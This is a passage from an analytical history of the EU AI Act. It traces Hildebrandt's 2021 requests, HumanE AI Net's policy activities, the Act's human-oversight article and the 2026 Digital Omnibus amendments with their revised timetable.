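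One of Moraes's examples also shows the limits of legal duties. Websites use cookie banners to comply with data protection law, but many banners steer people into accepting more tracking than they need or realise. Ethical requirements may need legal force to be effective, but regulators still have to check how companies comply.

### Hildebrandt's requests and the final Act

Hildebrandt had sent the Commission her detailed views two months earlier. In *The proposal for an EU AI Act of 21 April 2021*, dated 19 July, Hildebrandt (2021) calls her first impression "one of awe" and then lists problems. CoHuBiCoL's *Hildebrandt provided feedback to the EC on the proposed AI Act* confirms that the paper went to the Commission's consultation. It gives her posts at VUB and Radboud University and does not name HumanE AI Net, so the paper was her own submission and not the network's.

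The table compares her main requests with the proposal and with the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) as adopted, before the July 2026 amendments.

| Subject | Hildebrandt's request | 2021 proposal | Final text (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Extend the ban to private companies | Banned only by or for public authorities | Banned for public and private bodies |
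| Emotion recognition | Ban it with narrow exceptions, such as health, or at least treat it as high-risk | Duty to inform people; high-risk only in some uses | Banned at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons; otherwise high-risk |
| Harm from manipulation | Do not require harm to an identifiable person | Physical or psychological harm to a person | Significant harm to a person or group |
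| Live biometric identification of suspects by police | Set a higher threshold for serious crime | Crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years | At least four years, and a shorter list of crimes |
| Insurance | Treat as high-risk for life, health, property and other insurance | Not on the high-risk list | High-risk for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance |
| Training data | Soften "free of errors and complete" | Data must be free of errors and complete | The same, but only "to the best extent possible" |
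| Human oversight | Replace "fully understand" with "relevant understanding" | Overseers must "fully understand" the system's capacities and limits | They must "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" |
| Independent assessment | Require it for every use on the high-risk list, perhaps after three years | Providers assess themselves, except for some biometric systems | Essentially unchanged |
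| Individual rights | Rights to object to decisions and to go to court, also through NGOs | None | Rights to complain to an authority and to get an explanation of some decisions |

She got most of what she wanted on wording. She objected to "fully understand" because even the developers of a deep learning system may not fully understand it, so the person overseeing it certainly cannot. The final phrase is close to the one she suggested. She had less success with the high-risk list. Besides insurance, she wanted to add energy use, housing, health apps not covered by medical device law, and all software meant to research, apply or decide the law. Legislators added dispute resolution outside the courts, but not lawyers' research tools or the housing market.

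Two of Hildebrandt's technical objections made little difference. The first was that accuracy is the wrong measure for people whom a system singles out. Suppose police scan 100,000 faces for ten wanted people, and the system finds all ten but wrongly flags 100 others. It classifies 99.9% of the faces correctly, but only one in eleven of the people it flags is wanted. Hildebrandt therefore wanted precision, the share of flagged people who are correctly flagged, and recall, the share of wanted people whom the system finds. The final Act requires providers to declare "relevant accuracy metrics" but does not specify either measure.

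Hildebrandt's second objection concerned the rules on data. Providers must take account of the setting where people will use a system, and the proposal presumed that they had done so if they trained and tested the system on data from that setting. She called this presumption "outrageous" because the world keeps changing, and data that fit a hospital's patients one year may not fit them later. The presumption is still in the final Act.

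The matches do not show that Hildebrandt influenced the law. The EU's data protection authorities had published a joint opinion on 18 June 2021, a month before her submission. She cites it on biometric identification, emotion recognition and social scoring. EDRi had asked for limits on emotion recognition in 2020. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), which traces how the list of bans grew, credits AlgorithmWatch, EDRi and Access Now with an important role in protecting fundamental rights during the negotiations. The similar wording on human oversight is more suggestive of influence, but "fully understand" was an obvious problem, and others could easily have proposed the same correction.

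The requests that failed would have changed who enforces the law. Hildebrandt feared that companies assessing themselves would overlook risks to fundamental rights, because they might not recognise these risks and had no incentive to look for them. Legislators kept self-assessment for most listed uses and added exceptions that let a provider conclude that a listed system is not high-risk. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), dangerous systems could escape regulation this way.

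Hildebrandt wanted individuals to be able to seek an injunction against a prohibited practice or a decision by a high-risk system, as she had recommended in her 2020 tutorial. The final Act lets anyone complain to a supervisory authority, and gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. It also amends an EU directive on collective actions so that consumer organisations can go to court on behalf of consumers. But it contains no general right to object to a decision and no individual right to an injunction. A rejected job applicant can find out what part a high-risk system played in the decision, but has to rely on other laws, such as the GDPR or non-discrimination law, to challenge it.

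## From ChatGPT to the AI Act in force, 2023–2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nineteen months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. The proposal barely covered such systems. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the word "chatbot" appeared once in its 108 pages and that the passages on AI-generated content dealt mostly with deepfakes. By mid-April 2023, members of the European Parliament were hurrying to update the draft. That month Tudorache, Benifei and Voss (2023), three of Parliament's negotiators on the Act, signed a letter calling on AI laboratories to be more open with regulators and to keep control of the "very powerful" systems they were building.

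On 11 May, members voted overwhelmingly to advance a revised draft. They wanted chatbots to have safeguards against producing content that is illegal in the EU, according to *MEPs push to bring chatbots like ChatGPT in line* (Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, 2023). Two weeks later, HumanE AI Net held an event in the Parliament's buildings.

### The event of 25 May 2023

The network organised the event with its sister networks, the laboratory confederation CLAIRE, several language technology projects and IRCAI, an AI research centre in Ljubljana under the auspices of UNESCO. The question was how Europe could become a leader in generative AI. In its announcement, DFKI listed five challenges for future AI systems:

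- learning complex models of the world;
- machine learning that works well and is fully explainable;
- adapting to open environments that keep changing;
- a deep understanding of people and social situations;
- self-reflection, meaning that a system can examine its own workings.

The fourth is the network's technical sense of "human-centric" almost word for word. None of the five concerns rights.

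DFKI also announced two political questions for discussion: what role the proposed AI law might play, and whether some areas of AI research needed a moratorium or similar restrictions. The announcement does not include the speakers' answers, and no recording or minutes of the event have surfaced.

The list of speakers is also incomplete. AI4Media (2023), one of the sister networks, announced that its coordinator, Ioannis Kompatsiaris, would take part. IRCAI reported afterwards that the speakers had signed a call for action, *Beyond ChatGPT: Europe Needs to Act Now*. Its 17 authors include Paul Lukowicz, Virginia Dignum and Marko Grobelnik from HumanE AI Net, and Dino Pedreschi, who led the network's work on social AI. Most of the 17 probably spoke, though some may only have signed.

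The call, published in June 2023, is the best evidence of what came out of the meeting. It predicted that most advanced AI systems would soon incorporate large generative models, so that whoever controlled the models would control AI and much of science. American companies owned the only widely used ones. Because the models carry values and views of the world, the call warned that dependence on them could in time damage European solidarity and democracy. It compared the situation to the loss of energy supplies after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and asked the EU and its member states to pay for the infrastructure to train European models at or beyond the state of the art.

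The authors wrote that Europe already led in regulation but that "regulation alone is not sufficient" to protect its values and interests. The preparatory project had used nearly the same wording in 2019. The authors took no position on the rules for general-purpose models that Parliament was adding at the time and did not mention a moratorium.

They also wanted the new models to be "compliant-by-design with the regulation". The network's own research plan had warned against "compliance by design", its term for automated compliance, and offered legal protection by design as the alternative. They probably meant only that models should obey the law from the start, but their call does not mention that alternative.

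The argument about dependence is stronger than the one about values. The Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so legislators can impose conditions on American models too, but they cannot make an American company offer a model in Europe or keep its price down. The authors also had an interest in the outcome, since laboratories like theirs would have been natural recipients of the money.

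On 7 November 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, Grobelnik was listed as a panellist in a European Parliament (2023) workshop programme. The panel was on the social and ethical effects of generative AI, and also included a Commission official and a researcher from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. The programme gives his affiliation as the Jožef Stefan Institute, not HumanE AI Net.

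### Two research agendas

The network's other route to policy-makers was research funding. On 14 September 2023, the EU's six networks of AI excellence centres announced *The Joint Strategic Research Agenda (SRA)* (2023). The six were HumanE AI Net, AI4Media, TAILOR, ELISE, ELSA and the robotics network euROBIN. HumanE AI Net had a smaller part in the agenda than TAILOR and ELISE, which led the work, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, a report by the coordination project VISION.

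The 2024 version of the research agenda sets out nine challenges, from using AI to speed up research to the technical foundations of trustworthy AI. According to the European Commission's programme page, *Networks of Excellence*, one new priority is to make foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) safe, reliable and compliant with regulation. The Commission presents the agenda as a possible basis for Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and for national funding, and as a call for policy-makers to coordinate what they fund. The agenda treats the AI Act as settled and compliance with it as a research problem.

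The joint agenda also fed into the plans of Adra, the AI, Data and Robotics Association. Adra is the Commission's partner in a public-private partnership and recommends topics for EU research calls. Its current plan is the *Strategic Research, Innovation, and Deployment Agenda 2025-2027* (Heintz, Belbachir and Curry, 2026). Fredrik Heintz, the first editor, coordinated TAILOR and had signed the 2023 call for action.

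Lukowicz and Grobelnik are among the contributors, as is Philipp Slusallek of DFKI, a former member of the expert group and a contact person for the 2019 project. The document dates from January 2026, well after the network closed, but it updates a text of February 2024, so the three may have contributed while the network still existed. Barry O'Sullivan, the expert group's vice-chair, was among the editors of Adra's previous agenda, from September 2020.

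The agenda has six priorities, which Adra calls "big tickets": technological foundations, general-purpose AI, shared data and models, robots, AI for science, and tools for compliance. Heintz and colleagues link the compliance tools to the Commission's effort to simplify its rules. They also welcome the Commission's April 2025 plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. The 2023 call was for this kind of spending, but many others had also demanded it, and nothing connects the plan to the call.

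### Advisory posts after 2020

Several researchers close to the network also advised governments and international organisations. They did so as individuals:

- **Global Partnership on AI.** This international body brings governments, researchers and companies together on AI policy. In its report for the period to August 2023, the network told the Commission that several of its researchers served there as experts, without naming them (CORDIS). Grobelnik was one by June 2023, according to the biographical notes in the call for action. By then he also sat on AI committees at the OECD, NATO and the Council of Europe.
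- **The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI.** Virginia Dignum joined when the UN Secretary-General set it up in October 2023.
- **Horizon Europe.** Fosca Giannotti of the Scuola Normale Superiore in Pisa, another author of the call, was by June 2023 Italy's delegate for the part of the programme that covers digital technology, industry and space.

The Global Partnership also shortlisted the network as one of the 30 most promising initiatives in responsible AI, but this recognition gave the network no role in policy.

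### The expert group's language in the final Act

The expert group's influence on the Act is easier to trace, because legislators named the Ethics Guidelines in the text. The force of the borrowed language depends on where in the Act it appears.

One of the Act's purposes, under Article 1, is to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the 2026 amendments kept this phrase. Article 1 is law, and a court can use it to interpret the rest of the Act, but it gives companies no specific duty. The Act does not define "human-centric" or "trustworthy". According to a recital, AI should be a tool for people and should increase their well-being, which is closer to the expert group's sense of "human-centric" than to the network's technical one.

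Recital 27 lists all seven of the group's requirements but calls them "non-binding ethical principles". Legislators kept the word "requirements" for the Act's own binding rules. Under the recital, developers should apply the principles "when possible", and companies, researchers and standards bodies are encouraged to draw on them for voluntary practices. Recital 7 adds that the common rules for high-risk systems should take the Guidelines into account. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot create duties.

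Article 95 obliges the Commission's AI Office and the member states to encourage and facilitate codes of conduct, but companies do not have to sign them. The codes can draw on the Guidelines and also cover energy use, AI literacy, inclusive design and the protection of vulnerable people. Societal and environmental well-being still depends heavily on such codes, as it did in the 2021 proposal.

By contrast, human oversight was only advice in the Guidelines but became a condition for selling a high-risk system under the Act. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design each such system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Providers must build in the necessary measures where technically feasible, or specify measures for the organisation that will use the system.

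A recruiter who oversees software that ranks job applicants, for instance, must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret the ranking correctly. The recruiter must also be able to ignore or reverse a result and stop the system. The software's provider must help the recruiter stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities.

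The duty in Article 14 is narrower than the guideline in two ways. It covers only high-risk systems, whereas the Guidelines were for all AI. It also leaves out the autonomy of the people a system affects, which was part of the original requirement of "human agency and oversight". In hiring, for example, Article 14 gives powers to the recruiter but not to the applicant.

### Where the network and the Act stand in December 2026

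HumanE AI Net's grant ended on 31 August 2024, thirty days after the Act entered into force. VISION describes five newer networks as taking over from the first generation until 2026 or 2027. ELSA, which works on secure and safe AI, and euROBIN began in 2022, and dAIEDGE, ELIAS and ENFIELD followed in 2023. The European Commission's *New Projects in AI, Data and Robotics* (2024) presents the three 2023 networks as an expansion of the "European AI lighthouse", a term the Commission had used in the White Paper. HumanE AI Net also helped to found the International AI Doctoral Academy, which offers shared courses for doctoral students and had 80 members by the time AI4Media reported on it to the Commission (CORDIS).

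The Act applies only in part. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend it through the "Digital Omnibus on AI" (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026, and the amendments took effect on 27 July, three days after publication (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The duties for many high-risk systems would otherwise have started to apply six days later.

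The table gives the current timetable, based on European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

| Date | What starts to apply | Effect of the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work | None |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; governance; most penalties | No delay |
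| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules; enforcement begins | High-risk duties no longer start here |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate content or child sexual abuse material | New |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment | Delayed by 16 months |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | Delayed by 12 months |

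The European Commission, in *AI Act*, counts the new ban as the ninth prohibited practice, whereas the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* counts it as two practices. The amendments were meant to simplify the Act, but according to the guide they rolled back nothing already in force, and the new ban made the Act slightly stricter.

For high-risk systems, the main change is the delay. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of these systems and had hoped for real cuts. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that the EU has only gained time. The unchanged wording of Article 14 supports that reading. But the delay has a real effect on job applicants, because until December 2027 the Act does not oblige makers of recruitment systems to provide for human oversight.

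One amendment could also reduce the duties themselves. The Commission can limit the Act's requirements, including the one on human oversight, for products where EU product law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products and requirements this affects, and the overall level of protection must not fall.

Late technical standards were one of the official reasons for the delay. A company that follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is legally presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one that August. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in development. If they are not ready by December 2027, providers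 will have to show compliance with duties such as human oversight without that presumption, or legislators will face pressure to postpone the duties again.
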